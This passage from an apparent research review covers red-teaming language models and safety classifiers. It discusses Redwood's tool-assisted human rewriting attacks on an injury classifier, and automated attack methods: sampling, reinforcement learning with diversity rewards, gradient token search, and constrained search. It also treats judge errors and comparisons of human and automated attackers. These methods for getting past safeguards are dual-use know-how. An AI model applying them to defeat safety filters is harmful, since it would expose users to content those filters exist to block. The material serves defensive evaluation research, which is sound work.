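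The tool also depends on access that most outsiders lack. It needs a new score from the classifier for every candidate word, and its highlighting needs the classifier's internal numbers. A developer testing its own classifier has both. The results are weaker evidence of what a customer could do to a classifier when the service hides its scores.

### How long a failure took to find

For the main test, contractors used the tool for 14 days against four versions of the classifier: the baseline, one that added the manual examples to its training data, one that also added the paraphrases, and one trained on all three sources. Each contractor received a different version each day, in random order, without knowing which it was. The screen always showed the threshold as 0.05, so contractors couldn't use it to identify the version. Two other contractors then labelled each submitted text, and a third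 settled disagreements.

The researchers divided the total time contractors spent on each version by the number of successful attacks, so the averages include time spent on failed attempts. In a smaller experiment, contractors also attacked the baseline and the final version without the tool. The table gives the average minutes per success, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version attacked | People without the tool | People with the tool |
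|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| Final | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed, with or without the tool. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that people without the tool took 2.2 times as long (interval 1.5 to 3.5). The tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final version. Given the width of the intervals, those ratios are too close to show that tools help more as a classifier improves.

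People using the tool needed more time per successful attack on each successive version of the classifier, from the baseline to the final one. The version trained on paraphrases therefore took longer to break than the version trained only on manual examples, although both took between 13 and 26 minutes. Training on paraphrases of old human attacks gave some protection against new attacks by people with the tool. The researchers conclude that the different attacks partly exploit the same weaknesses.

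An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger, tenfold benefit from the tool. Ziegler and colleagues asked one contractor to attack a classifier trained on the manual examples and paraphrases. The contractor succeeded once every 20 minutes with word suggestions, but only once in 3.5 hours without them. One success is very little evidence. If successes arrive at random at a steady rate, one in 3.5 hours is compatible with a true average as short as 38 minutes, which would make the tool less than twice as fast, about what the later experiment measured.

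Redwood also estimated that finding one failure of the baseline by labelling random texts would take about 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000, compared with about $8 for a contractor with the tool. At the same hourly pay, 20 minutes of unaided work would cost about $12, so nearly all of the saving came from having a person attack the classifier on purpose, and comparatively little from the tool. Random sampling does, however, find failures that the generator would really produce, whereas contractors could write whatever they liked.

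A labelling mistake also affected the times. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, labellers in the final tests could answer only "Yes" or "No", with no "Unsure" option. Many borderline texts therefore counted as successes, and 84% of the 1,584 submitted rewrites received a "Yes". With stricter labels, each success would have taken longer, and the benefit of training might have looked larger than a doubling, because contractors produced more borderline texts against the tougher versions.

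### Attacks aimed at other versions

The researchers next tested each version of the classifier on the rewrites aimed at the other three. A version always misses the rewrites aimed at itself, because the tool accepted only texts that got past that version. This test comes close to showing whether a failure survives retraining on another attacker's examples.

Later versions of the classifier were better at catching rewrites aimed at other versions. The final version caught most of the rewrites aimed at earlier ones. Rewrites aimed at the final version fooled the earlier ones almost as often as they fooled it.

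Ziegler and colleagues infer that most of the remaining failures had been there from the start and that retraining had opened few new gaps. If so, contractors attacking the baseline could in principle have found the same failures, but they found easier ones first. The failures an attacker finds would then depend on how hardened the target is, as well as on who is attacking. Comparing people who attack a weak classifier with a program that attacks a strong one could easily make the program seem better at finding hard failures, when the difference came from the targets.

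These rewrites all came from people using the same tool, so the comparison doesn't cover failures that a different attacker might find. No program attacked the finished classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on people's attacks protects a classifier from automated attacks.

### Milder failures, and no change on ordinary text

The failures also became somewhat less severe as the classifier was trained on more attacks. The worst of ten sampled rewrites aimed at the baseline made it clear that a character had lost a hand. The worst of ten aimed at the final version implied that a character's father was dead by having him appear in the afterlife.

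The ratings in this comparison come from a small sample and a single rater, and they are also hard to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues defined egregiousness as a combination of how severe an injury is and how likely the text is to contain one, so a certain scratch and a possible death could receive the same score. A falling average may mean that the injuries became less serious, or only that the descriptions became less direct. The two examples above look more like the latter.

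Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Of the 2,447 injuries in the fresh test snippets, the version with manual examples missed three and each of the others missed two. False positives stayed between 24.5% and 27.8% without a clear trend. At looser thresholds, which gave more misses to compare, the later versions also did about as well as the baseline.

All these misses came from just four distinct texts. The researchers considered one clearly injurious because it mentioned a new character who had died, and only the final classifier caught it. The other three were open to dispute. Catching one more text is not evidence that the classifier improved, but with so few texts missed, there was little room to measure an improvement.

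The number of misses doesn't directly give the rate at which the whole system would produce injuries. Some prompts, such as the middle of a sword fight, lead to mostly injurious continuations, and the classifier rejects many before it accepts one. The finished system still has to answer those prompts, but they are rare among accepted test sentences. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to prompts whose continuations seldom pass:

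failure rate = Σ *w*·*c* / Σ *w*, with *w* = 1/*p*

Here *c* is 1 if an accepted sentence contains an injury and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the share of 100 sampled continuations of the same prompt that pass. If only one continuation in ten passes, the prompt counts ten times. The estimated failure rate per 100,000 was 3.0 for the baseline (interval 0 to 7.0) and 2.2 for the final version (interval 0 to 5.6). Given these intervals, the estimates show no sign of a difference, and the researchers warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger.

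### Why the design can't rank the attackers

The researchers kept the total amount of training data constant by removing an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added. The final version trained on 18,910 adversarial examples and about 147,300 ordinary ones. The improvement therefore came from the kind of data, not the amount. This is a strength of the study, and it answers the study's main question of whether adversarial training works.

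This experiment cannot rank the three sources. Each version of the classifier was trained on all the earlier data, so none learned from paraphrases alone or from tool-assisted rewrites alone. The sources were also added in a fixed order. By the time contractors received the tool, the classifier had already learned from the first two sources, and the easiest failures were gone. If the tool had come first, contractors using it might have found many of the failures that unaided people found, leaving the harder ones for the unaided people.

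There were also more than eight paraphrases for each manual example. If the paraphrases added more protection overall, that could be because there were more of them, and if they added less, each one helped far less than a manual example. In a side experiment, the researchers included the human-written examples three to five times as often during training and saw almost no effect, but they didn't measure this rigorously. Repeating old attacks is also a poor guide to how much new ones would help.

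The main test also favoured the last source. Contractors attacked all four versions with the tool that had produced the final batch of training data, and only the final version had been trained on rewrites of that kind. A fair comparison would train a separate copy of the classifier on each source, with equal numbers of examples. Redwood left that comparison to later tests of mixed training data.

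### The team's second look

In September 2022 the Redwood team published a much less favourable assessment of its work and said its first public account had been too positive. The project had aimed for a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced an injury, and it had failed by that standard. Random sampling found failures no less often after adversarial training, and severe failures remained. The team did not claim to have shown that adversarial training doesn't work, because its own choices during training could explain the weak results.

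The clearest new evidence was an attack by one of the researchers, who used the tool and some of his own writing. His continuation stated outright that a character had died instantly and gruesomely, then added a string of unrelated phrases. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below even the strict threshold. The attack took about 40 minutes. Contractors with the tool had needed an average of 26 minutes per failure, but most of the failures they found were borderline.

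One success doesn't establish an average of 40 minutes, but it does show that the classifier would let through worse examples than the contractors found. People using the same software also found different kinds of failure. In the published paper, Ziegler and colleagues found that researchers using the tool produced more direct injuries than the contractors did, partly because they searched differently.

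A reader later gave the researcher's text to GPT-3, which recognised the injury when prompted to work through the text step by step. The team reasonably replied that the attack had been tailored to one classifier. The fair test of another model is how quickly someone with the same tool can break that model.

The instructions probably explain much of the contractors' drift towards borderline cases. The researchers had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and an easy way to lower the score is to make the injury less explicit. The researchers also gave them feedback on labels. During the third round, the share of their rewrites that labellers marked "Yes" rose from 40% to 70%, while "Unsure" fell from 30% to 20%. Many of the "Yes" texts were still borderline.

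The team also found that the classifier had hardly learned its adversarial examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it marked more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless. Labellers had marked 79% of the rewrites in the training set as injurious, presumably counting those marked "Unsure". The team thought the model was too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 injurious attacks.

Both this and the doubled attack times can be true because the thresholds differ. Suppose retraining raises the score of a typical rewrite from 0.001 to 0.01. A filter set at 0.002 will now block it, so the contractor has to keep working, but a filter set at 0.5 will still pass it. Redwood's improvement may depend heavily on its strict threshold, and a service that can't block a quarter of harmless texts might have gained much less from the same training.

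### Recognising the attackers' style

The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot texts produced with the tool, not from getting better at recognising injuries. Those texts have telltale signs, such as odd word choices and padding. A classifier that had only learned to flag these signs would do well against the same contractors using the same tool, but no better than before against anyone else.

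The results on ordinary text didn't improve, which fits this explanation, but each version missed only two or three examples, too few to rule out most other explanations. Vidgen and colleagues' classifier did worse on examples from unfamiliar annotators, which is stronger evidence.

In Redwood's tests, unaided contractors also needed twice as long to beat the final version, and their attacks would not have contained the tool's odd substitutions. This is evidence against the explanation that the classifier had only learned to spot the tool. However, the classifier could also have learned the unaided contractors' writing habits, because its training data included their attacks and thousands of paraphrases of them.

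The scores also suggest that the classifier recognised the style only weakly, if at all. If it had reliably recognised tool-assisted rewrites but had no other information about them, the best score for each would have been about 0.79, the share with a positive label. It scored almost all of them below 0.5. But with a threshold of 0.002, even weak recognition of the style would have been enough to block many of them.

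A developer could test this explanation by asking contractors to write harmless texts with the same tool. If the classifier blocks those much more often than ordinary harmless texts, it is reacting to the style. The developer could also test the classifier on attacks by people whose work is not in the training data. Redwood's false-positive rates can't show whether the explanation is right, because they come from ordinary stories that nobody had edited to fool a classifier.

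### What the team would have done differently

The team's first proposal was to reward contractors for writing the most severe injury that still got past the classifier, instead of for getting the lowest score. Better tools would help them do this. The team suspected that the tool would help much more with this task than with finding borderline cases, because disguising a plain injury took several rounds of word substitutions that would be tedious to find by hand. It hadn't tested this, or measured how much the highlighting and the suggested replacements each contributed.

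The second proposal was to retrain much more often. During the third round, the team had updated the classifier only once, and many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. With small batches and frequent retraining, a trick would stop working soon after someone discovered it, and contractors would have to find a new one. The team hoped this would also address the problem of style. Once the classifier could recognise the signs of an attack, only attacks without those signs would get through, and training on them should improve the classifier on ordinary text as well. This would require quick labelling.

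The team also regretted the choice of task. The classifier could fail because it didn't understand a scene, and a larger model would have fixed some of those failures, but this would have taught little about adversarial training. The team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the story generator to avoid them, so that a model could fail only if it was able to describe an injury. This is less attractive for a safety classifier that guards someone else's model, because text the classifier is too weak to understand can still harm users, and a developer needs to find those failures too.

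All of these changes still rely on an attacker producing a text that fools the classifier, which Ziegler and colleagues point out may not be possible for some failures. In an example they call contrived, a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input, a number that is practically impossible to choose in advance, begins with a long run of zeros. Someone who inspected the model might discover this rule but still be unable to write an input that triggers it. Ziegler and colleagues propose relaxing the attacker's task so that evidence of such a weakness would count without a working example.

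## How do machines generate attacks, and how do they know that an attack worked?

An automated attacker has a generator that proposes texts and a judge that decides whether each one worked. Language models have made it easy to generate fluent texts. Judging is harder, because training pushes the generator towards whatever the judge counts as a success, which can include harmless texts that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. The generator also gets no reward for a harmful text that the judge fails to recognise, so it can only learn to find failures that the judge can detect.

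The main experiments with such attackers targeted chat models, where the judge reads the model's answer. An attacker targeting a safety classifier gets a score immediately, but it still needs a judge to decide whether a low-scoring text is harmful.

### Sampling from a language model

The simplest method is to generate many texts and keep those that work. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this method on a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. One copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked each answer as offensive or not. The attacker needed only the chatbot's replies, not access to its internals.

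The attacking model's prompt was little more than the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The model generated 500,000 distinct questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Many of the questions were ordinary small talk, such as asking about someone's most embarrassing moment or what they would do on a day without rules. Sampling tends to find failures like these, which a user could run into by accident. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the opening questions that Xu and colleagues' paid attackers wrote.

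The researchers then used these failures to find more. They put five earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to *e*^(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and *T* is 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. This raised the success rate and kept the questions about as varied. Fine-tuning the attacker on the questions that had drawn offensive replies raised success by a similar amount but made the questions more alike.

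The judge in this experiment was a smaller Gopher model that the researchers had trained on Xu and colleagues' conversations, so its standard for an offensive reply came from failures that human attackers had already found. Even so, of the 100 noun phrases most likely to make a reply count as offensive, 37 never appeared in the human conversations. But half a million questions would produce some new phrases through volume alone, and a new phrase is not always a new kind of failure.

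### Rewarding success, and the collapse that follows

Reinforcement learning trains the generator itself, rewarding each attack it writes and making highly rewarded attacks more likely. Perez and colleagues used the reward −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the judge's estimated probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 when *r* is 50% and 4.6 when *r* is 99%.

Mode collapse follows almost directly from this objective. The generator maximises its average reward, and the average is highest when every output is the single best attack. A second, different attack that works slightly less well only lowers it. To counter this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the generator's starting behaviour:

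loss = *α* × (distance from the starting model) + (1 − *α*) × (reinforcement learning loss)

With *α* at 0.3, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With *α* at 0.4, the questions were about as successful and as varied as the ones people had written. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have chosen 0.3 and collected thousands of examples of mostly the same failure.

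Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, attacked the problem at OpenAI by splitting the task in two. A language model first produced thousands of specific goals, each with its own test of success, such as whether an answer explains in detail how to embezzle money. The researchers then trained an attacker to reach whatever goal it received. It made several attempts at each goal, and its reward combined four terms:

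reward = success × similarity to an example × novelty × brevity

Because the terms are multiplied together, a high score on one cannot make up for a near-zero score on another. The similarity term applies to the first attempt and keeps it close to a sample attack for that goal. From the second attempt on, a novelty term replaces it, equal to 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. The brevity term is included because the attacker could otherwise raise its novelty score by adding padding.

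Two attacks can pursue different goals with the same trick, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column. The researchers therefore also tried measuring novelty in style alone. They represented each attack as a list of numbers, φ(*p*), and subtracted the part that lay in the directions along which the goals themselves varied. If *P* is the projection onto those directions, then

φ_style(*p*) = φ(*p*) − φ(*p*)*P*

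and only the remainder counts towards novelty. The table shows the results of jailbreak attacks by attackers the size of GPT-3.5 on GPT-4 Turbo. Success is the share of attempts, as judged by OpenAI's moderation model, and higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Training of the attacker | Success | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
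| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Added reward for differing from earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals and tests | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals and tests, plus novelty | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals and tests, plus novelty of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Giving up 17 percentage points of success made the attacks roughly ten times as varied in style, which is a good trade for anyone collecting training data. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers trained only three attackers of each kind and the results varied a lot between them. The diversity score is also imperfect, since attacks from the method in the third row scored well above those trained only for success on diversity, yet looked much the same to a human reader.

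Like sampling, this method needs only the target's replies and a judge. It tends to find a small number of tactics that work repeatedly. The novelty reward increases that number but doesn't eliminate the tendency.

### Gradient search over tokens

Someone with access to a model's internal numbers can compute which changes to a text would help most. If *L* measures how far the attack is from succeeding and *e* stands for a token's embedding, then replacing token *a* with token *b* at position *i* changes *L* by approximately

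(*e*_b − *e*_a) · ∂*L*/∂*e*_i

The program ranks possible replacements by this estimate, tests the most promising ones on the model, keeps the best and starts again. Redwood's rewriting tool used the size of the same gradient to show a person which words were influential. Gradient search also uses the gradient's direction, and no person checks whether the result makes sense.

This method is better suited to attacking a classifier than a chat model, because a classifier outputs a single number that the program can lower directly. A chat model produces words one at a time, so the attacker has to use a substitute goal, such as raising the probability that the answer opens by agreeing to a harmful request.

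Gradient search has a mixed record against chat models. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists results for GCG, a widely used form of gradient search, on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 32% of the requests against Llama 2 7B and 44% against Llama 3 8B, but only 2% against a hardened version of Llama 3. Against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, whose weights are private, it succeeded on 12.5% and 3%. These results don't measure how well GCG would do against a stand-alone classifier whose developer holds the weights, where it should be considerably stronger.

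Gradient search typically finds near-gibberish strings that change the classifier's score for reasons a reader couldn't guess. The classifier can be confidently wrong about these strings, but many of them are easy to detect with a simple check for improbable text. Beutel and colleagues left the method out of their work because real users, even hostile ones, are unlikely to type such strings.

Attacks are easier to label when the program only adds a string to the end of a harmful request, because the request is unchanged and the text stays harmful. If the program is allowed to change any word, it can lower a classifier's score by removing the harm.

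### Search with limits on repetition

A program can also keep a collection of attacks and improve it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from seed prompts in six categories of failure, including misuse of tools and disclosure of private data. A language model rewrites the prompts by changing words, sentence structure or context. A detector scores the target's answers, and the program keeps rewrites that score higher or add something new.

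The program looks for the set of prompts with the highest total score, under three limits:

- the set holds no more than 1,000 prompts
- its diversity is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1
- it triggers failures in at least 80% of the categories

The attacker again needs only the target's replies. The target was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the researchers removed the limits one at a time.

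| Limits in force | Vulnerabilities found | Categories reached | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |
| No limit on the number of prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 | 0.83 |

The third row is the most useful because it shows what happened without a coverage requirement. The program found almost as many vulnerabilities, and the diversity score hardly changed, but all of them fell into just two categories. Varied wording therefore isn't evidence that the failures themselves are varied. Doubling the prompt limit to 2,000 only raised the total from 47 to 49. These counts are small and come from one main target, so a difference of a few vulnerabilities means nothing by itself.

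The detector affects which failures this method can find. One of the detector's three parts scores each answer by its similarity to the closest stored example of a known failure. An answer that fails in a way unlike any stored example scores low on this part, however bad it is.

### Redwood's failed attacker

When Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to attack their injury classifier, they had no existing detector to identify the classifier's mistakes. Rewarding low scores alone would have been useless, since a sentence about the weather correctly gets a low score.

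Their solution was to train two classifiers on somewhat different data and reward the generator for texts on which the two gave very different answers. If one classifier rates a text as very likely to describe an injury and the other rates it as very unlikely, at least one of them is wrong. The team tried using this reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the generator, and with FUDGE, which uses a separate predictor to steer the generator's choice of words.

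Neither approach worked well. The team wanted text describing an injury that one classifier had missed, but often the text was harmless and the other classifier had wrongly flagged it. The generator also suffered from mode collapse. The team moved on without rigorously measuring either problem and left open the possibility that a better attempt would succeed.

The study's other results explain the large number of false positives. In the final test on ordinary snippets, the baseline classifier missed two injuries and blocked about 24,900 harmless texts. A generator rewarded for any mistake will find the more common kind first. That ratio is only a rough guide, because it depends on Redwood's very strict threshold, while the generator's reward came from differences in score. But any cautiously set filter will make far more mistakes on harmless text than on harmful text.

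Another weakness of rewarding disagreement is that the generator gets nothing for finding harmful text that both classifiers pass. Two similar models trained on mostly the same data will share many blind spots, and these are the kind of failure most likely to survive another round of training.

### Would a better judge replace the classifier?

The difficulty goes beyond this one experiment. To reward an attacker properly, a developer needs a judge that is more accurate than the classifier on the texts where the classifier fails. But Ziegler and colleagues point out that the developer could use such a judge as the new classifier, and the attacker would again have no judge better than its target.

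This argument is convincing when the judge and the classifier are the same size and have the same information and time. It is weaker when the judge is larger or has more information or time, because a developer may be unable to use that judge as a filter.

The most obvious reason is cost. The paper assumes that people can carefully read tens of thousands of texts during training but not hundreds of millions once the classifier is in use, and the same can be true of a large model that reasons at length before it answers. If such a judge costs one cent per text, checking 50,000 attacks would cost $500, while checking 100 million user messages would cost $1 million. In Redwood's case, GPT-3 recognised an injury in a text that the much smaller filter had passed, though a single example is weak evidence.

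A developer can still train the small filter on the large judge's labels, so part of the argument holds. How much of it holds depends on what a small model can learn. Redwood's team thought its classifier was too small to learn much from thousands of attacks.

The judge may also have more information than the filter. A classifier that screens requests has to decide before any answer exists, whereas a judge can read one or more answers. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that reads only the prompt can learn some of this extra information. The researchers sent generated prompts to six small chat models and scored each prompt from 0 to 6 by how many gave an unsafe answer. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter "verifier" to predict the score from the prompt alone. Prompts that the verifier scored 6 later drew unsafe answers from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude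 3.5 44% of the time, compared with 78% and 29% for prompts scored 5. However, the verifier predicts whether an attack works on chat models, which is not quite the same as whether a prompt is harmful.

An attacker can start with a request that is known to be harmful and disguise it, so it has the label from the start. The filter receives only the disguised version, and no amount of training would give it the attacker's information about where the text came from.

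The argument limits automated attackers but doesn't rule them out. Except for those that preserve a known label, the methods above can reward an attacker for a failure the filter misses only if the best judge that is practical to run catches it. If both miss a failure, finding it takes luck or a person who can recognise the harm.

### Where the label can come from

A program can generate attacks by rewording texts already labeled harmful. The rewording can remove the harm, as it did in many of Redwood's paraphrases, only 21% of which described an injury. Rewarding the program for staying close to the original, as Beutel and colleagues do with a similarity term, reduces this risk, but a rewrite can be almost identical to the original and still lack the one word that made it harmful.

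The usual way to check whether an attack worked is to ask a judge model, and the result depends heavily on the question. Beutel and colleagues scored their jailbreak attacks a second time, asking whether each answer met the goal the attacker had been given. For attackers trained only for success, the success rate fell from 96% to 0%. It was 15% for those with separate goals and tests, and 3% for those with the novelty rewards. The moderation model's earlier scores weren't necessarily wrong, because an answer can be unsafe but unrelated to the assigned goal. But the attackers had mostly learned to pass the moderation model's check and ignore the goals, and the researchers warn that such an attacker may be exploiting weaknesses in the judge rather than the target.

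The same attackers had less opportunity to do this in a second experiment, on prompt injection, where the test for each goal was the only measure of success. Training raised their success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, while the diversity score fell only slightly, from 0.23 to about 0.20.

Using a safety classifier to judge whether attacks worked can reveal weaknesses in a chat model, but it cannot find the classifier's own false negatives. Diao and colleagues used one such classifier, Llama Guard 2, as their judge, and Hu and colleagues used another, Llama Guard 3, for much of their work. If an attack draws out a harmful answer that Llama Guard labels safe, the researchers record the attack as a failure.

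Perez and colleagues recommend having people review the texts that an inaccurate classifier flags. They also suggest lowering the classifier's threshold so that it misses fewer failures, which is sensible when reviewers will remove the extra false positives. Human review is the most reliable way to filter out harmless texts flagged by mistake, but it doesn't give perfect labels. Redwood's labellers disagreed on one in ten adversarial examples.

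One approach is to choose a goal that a program can verify. Perez and colleagues searched the chatbot's replies for 13 consecutive words that also appeared in its training data, and found 1,709 cases. They also searched for text formatted like contact details. Of 100,000 replies to questions asking for a phone number, 3,206 contained one. Some were real helplines given in the wrong context, and in one case the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own.

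Even here, the program checks whether the output matches a pattern, not whether it is harmful. When asked about US Social Security numbers, the model gave 825 different numbers in the right format, and anyone counting matches would have reported them all as leaks. Only 32 appeared in the training data, of which 31 looked fake, like 123-45-6789, and one was possibly real.

This kind of verification is also hard to apply to a safety classifier. A developer can write a program to check whether an agent sent an email, but a program that could check whether any text is harmful, quickly and at low cost, would itself be the classifier developers are trying to build. Redwood's argument applies in full here.

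### How wrong labels get into the training data

Few published figures exist for the accuracy of judges on freshly generated attacks. Wei and colleagues report 89% accuracy for their detector, measured against expert judgement. That figure is rough, because their paper gives two different sets of results for the system without its rewriting module, one with 76% accuracy and 42 vulnerabilities and the other with 88% and 35. They advise treating the detector's scores as signals for an auditor.

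Whether 89% accuracy is adequate for labeling a training set depends on how many of the generated texts are harmful. Suppose a program produces 10,000 texts that a classifier passes, and a judge labels them. For simplicity, assume that the judge correctly labels 89% of the harmful texts and 89% of the harmless ones.

| Share truly harmful | Harmful texts labelled harmful | Harmless texts labelled harmful | Share of "harmful" labels that are right |
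|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 5% | 445 | 1,045 | 30% |
| 21% | 1,869 | 869 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,450 | 550 | 89% |

At 5%, more than two-thirds of the supposed attacks are harmless texts. Training on them would increase false positives by teaching the classifier to block material it had rightly passed. The judge would also mark 55 harmful texts as safe. The classifier already passes these, so training on them as safe examples would reinforce its mistake on the failures that are hardest to detect.

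Using the judge only to sort texts for people avoids most of the damage from its errors. If people read the 1,490 texts labeled "harmful", they find 445 of the 500 real failures with about 15% of the work of reading everything. To find any of the other 55, they would also have to read a sample of the texts that the judge did not label "harmful".

Real errors are likely to be worse than the table shows, because it assumes that the generator does not adapt to the judge. A generator trained on the judge's verdicts learns to produce whatever the judge marks as a success. If it finds a harmless phrase that the judge wrongly marks as a success, mode collapse can turn that one error into thousands of training examples. An accuracy figure from an earlier audit would not reveal this problem.

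Repeated tries inflate reported success in a similar way. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 2% of harmless answers harmful, and an attacker gets 30 tries per goal. If the errors are independent, a target that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, of the goals.

### What attackers gained in 2025 and 2026

Newer attack programs produce more varied attacks and need less human help. Diao and colleagues dropped the seed prompts that most earlier programs started from. They gave the attacking model descriptions of different people, had it write a request from each person's point of view, and sent weak prompts back to it to improve. The resulting prompts transferred well from the six small models to larger ones from other developers.

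Diao and colleagues also compare their prompts with four human-written sets, which drew unsafe answers no more than 8% of the time from any model tested. This is weak evidence about human attackers, because the sets were public collections that nobody had aimed at these models, and developers may have trained on them. Another result is more relevant to detection. On a measure where a lower percentage means a model has more trouble identifying the risk in a prompt, GPT-4o scored 70% on the harder AutoRed set and at least 99% on every human-written one. The AutoRed prompts may hide their harm better, or some may contain less harm. These explanations are difficult to tell apart because a guard model was the only judge.

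Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, give their attacker a written safety policy, for example on violent crime, and have it generate 20,000 prompts that might lead to a violation. The target answers each prompt five times, and a prompt counts as successful only if the judge marks all five answers unsafe. This rule removes most of the judge's random errors, but not its consistent ones. The researchers then train the attacker on pairs of successful and unsuccessful prompts, which they can choose to favour success, variety or resemblance to real users' writing.

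Against Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained attacker succeeded with 21% of its prompts and passed the 10% mark on 9 of 14 policies. Training for success alone raised these figures to 56% and 13 policies, but reduced the number of distinct topics per policy from 196 to 182. When the researchers removed near-duplicates from the training pairs and added pairs that favoured natural writing, the attacker succeeded with 48% of its prompts, passed the 10% mark on 12 policies, and covered 321 topics per policy. Careful selection of training examples improved both success and variety over the untrained attacker, which the rewards in the 2024 experiments had not done.

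Training the attacker on nine policies also raised its success rate on five others it had not been trained on. With more than about 3,000 training examples per policy, results on the unfamiliar policies got worse because the attacker had become too specialised. The attacker kept most of its success when it was retrained after the developers hardened the target. This was a first step towards the self-play methods that train both models together. Other programs recombine tactics that people have already used.

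On HarmBench, the untrained attacker achieved 99.5% of the goals against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5. It used 30 prompts per goal, which the researchers had picked from 1,000 by trying them on smaller models. Both targets date from 2024, however, and GPT-4o judged the answers from both, including its own. With 30 attempts per goal, even a low false-positive rate could account for part of the score.

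## Who finds more when people and machines attack the same target?

Two large comparisons from 2025 had opposite results. On a public hacking platform, users who automated their attacks beat more challenges than those who typed them by hand. In a competition later that year, human competitors collectively beat every defended agent they faced, while a search program beat about two-thirds. Differences in persistence, headcount and rewards could explain much of both results. The widest published gap favours machines: GPT-Red, an attacker model trained against its target, scored 84%, compared with 13% for people.

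None of these attackers faced a classifier that scores text for harm. The closest targets were detectors that look for prompt injection in what an agent reads, and both people and programs got past them.

### Was it the person or the conversation?

Early work seemed to show a large human advantage. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers to attack defended chat models in conversation, and compared them with six automated attacks on four defences. The red teamers achieved more than 70% of the goals on HarmBench, while reported success rates for automated single-message attacks on the same defences were in the single digits. The red teamers also recovered dual-use biology knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to make it forget it. The researchers published 537 successful conversations containing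 2,912 prompts, or about five prompts each.

These attackers had two advantages over the programs, because they were human and could read each answer before writing the next message. To measure each advantage separately, a researcher would need to test both people and programs in single-message attacks and in attacks over several turns. Li and colleagues gave people several turns and programs only one, partly because few automated attacks at the time could use more than one turn.

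Several turns help because an attacker can open with something harmless, see how the model reacts and change course. A program can do this too if it reads the replies. In J2, a 2025 system by Kritz and colleagues, a language model takes the red teamer's place. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites J2 as evidence that the most capable model attackers perform about as well as experienced human red teamers. Much of the 2024 gap therefore probably came from the use of several turns rather than from anything only people can do. However, J2's attacking models were also stronger than those of 2024, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of turns. Isolating it would require running the same attacking model with one turn and with several.

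People and machines can also succeed equally often but find different failures. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* notes that people often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs, which programs with access to a model's internals find. These programs usually succeed more often than language models that imitate human attackers.

Harm spread over several turns can also get past a classifier that reads one message at a time, whether the attacker is a person or a program. When attackers submit single texts and see the scores, as Redwood's contractors did, the scores give them feedback as a chat model's replies would. A program can use that feedback as readily as a person can.

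### Automation on a hacking platform

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free platform where users try to get guarded chatbots to reveal a secret string. Users can type into a chat window or send requests from a script, and the platform supplies sample code. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. A submitted secret is either right or wrong, so the study avoids the errors that judge models make.

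Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Each figure is the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user ever obtained the secret. A pair counts as automated if the user automated at any point, and as manual if they never did. Of the 347 automated pairs, the 160 that used only scripts succeeded 76.9% of the time, and the 187 that mixed scripts with typing succeeded 63.1% of the time.

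Mulla and colleagues describe 5.2% as the share of users who automated in one place and as the share of attacks in another. It appears to be the share of user-challenge pairs, since the users listed for each challenge in their table add up to 6,627, and 347 is 5.2% of that.

The share of attacks was far larger. The paper gives averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. Those averages are too high for the number of sessions it reports, but they fit if they refer to pairs:

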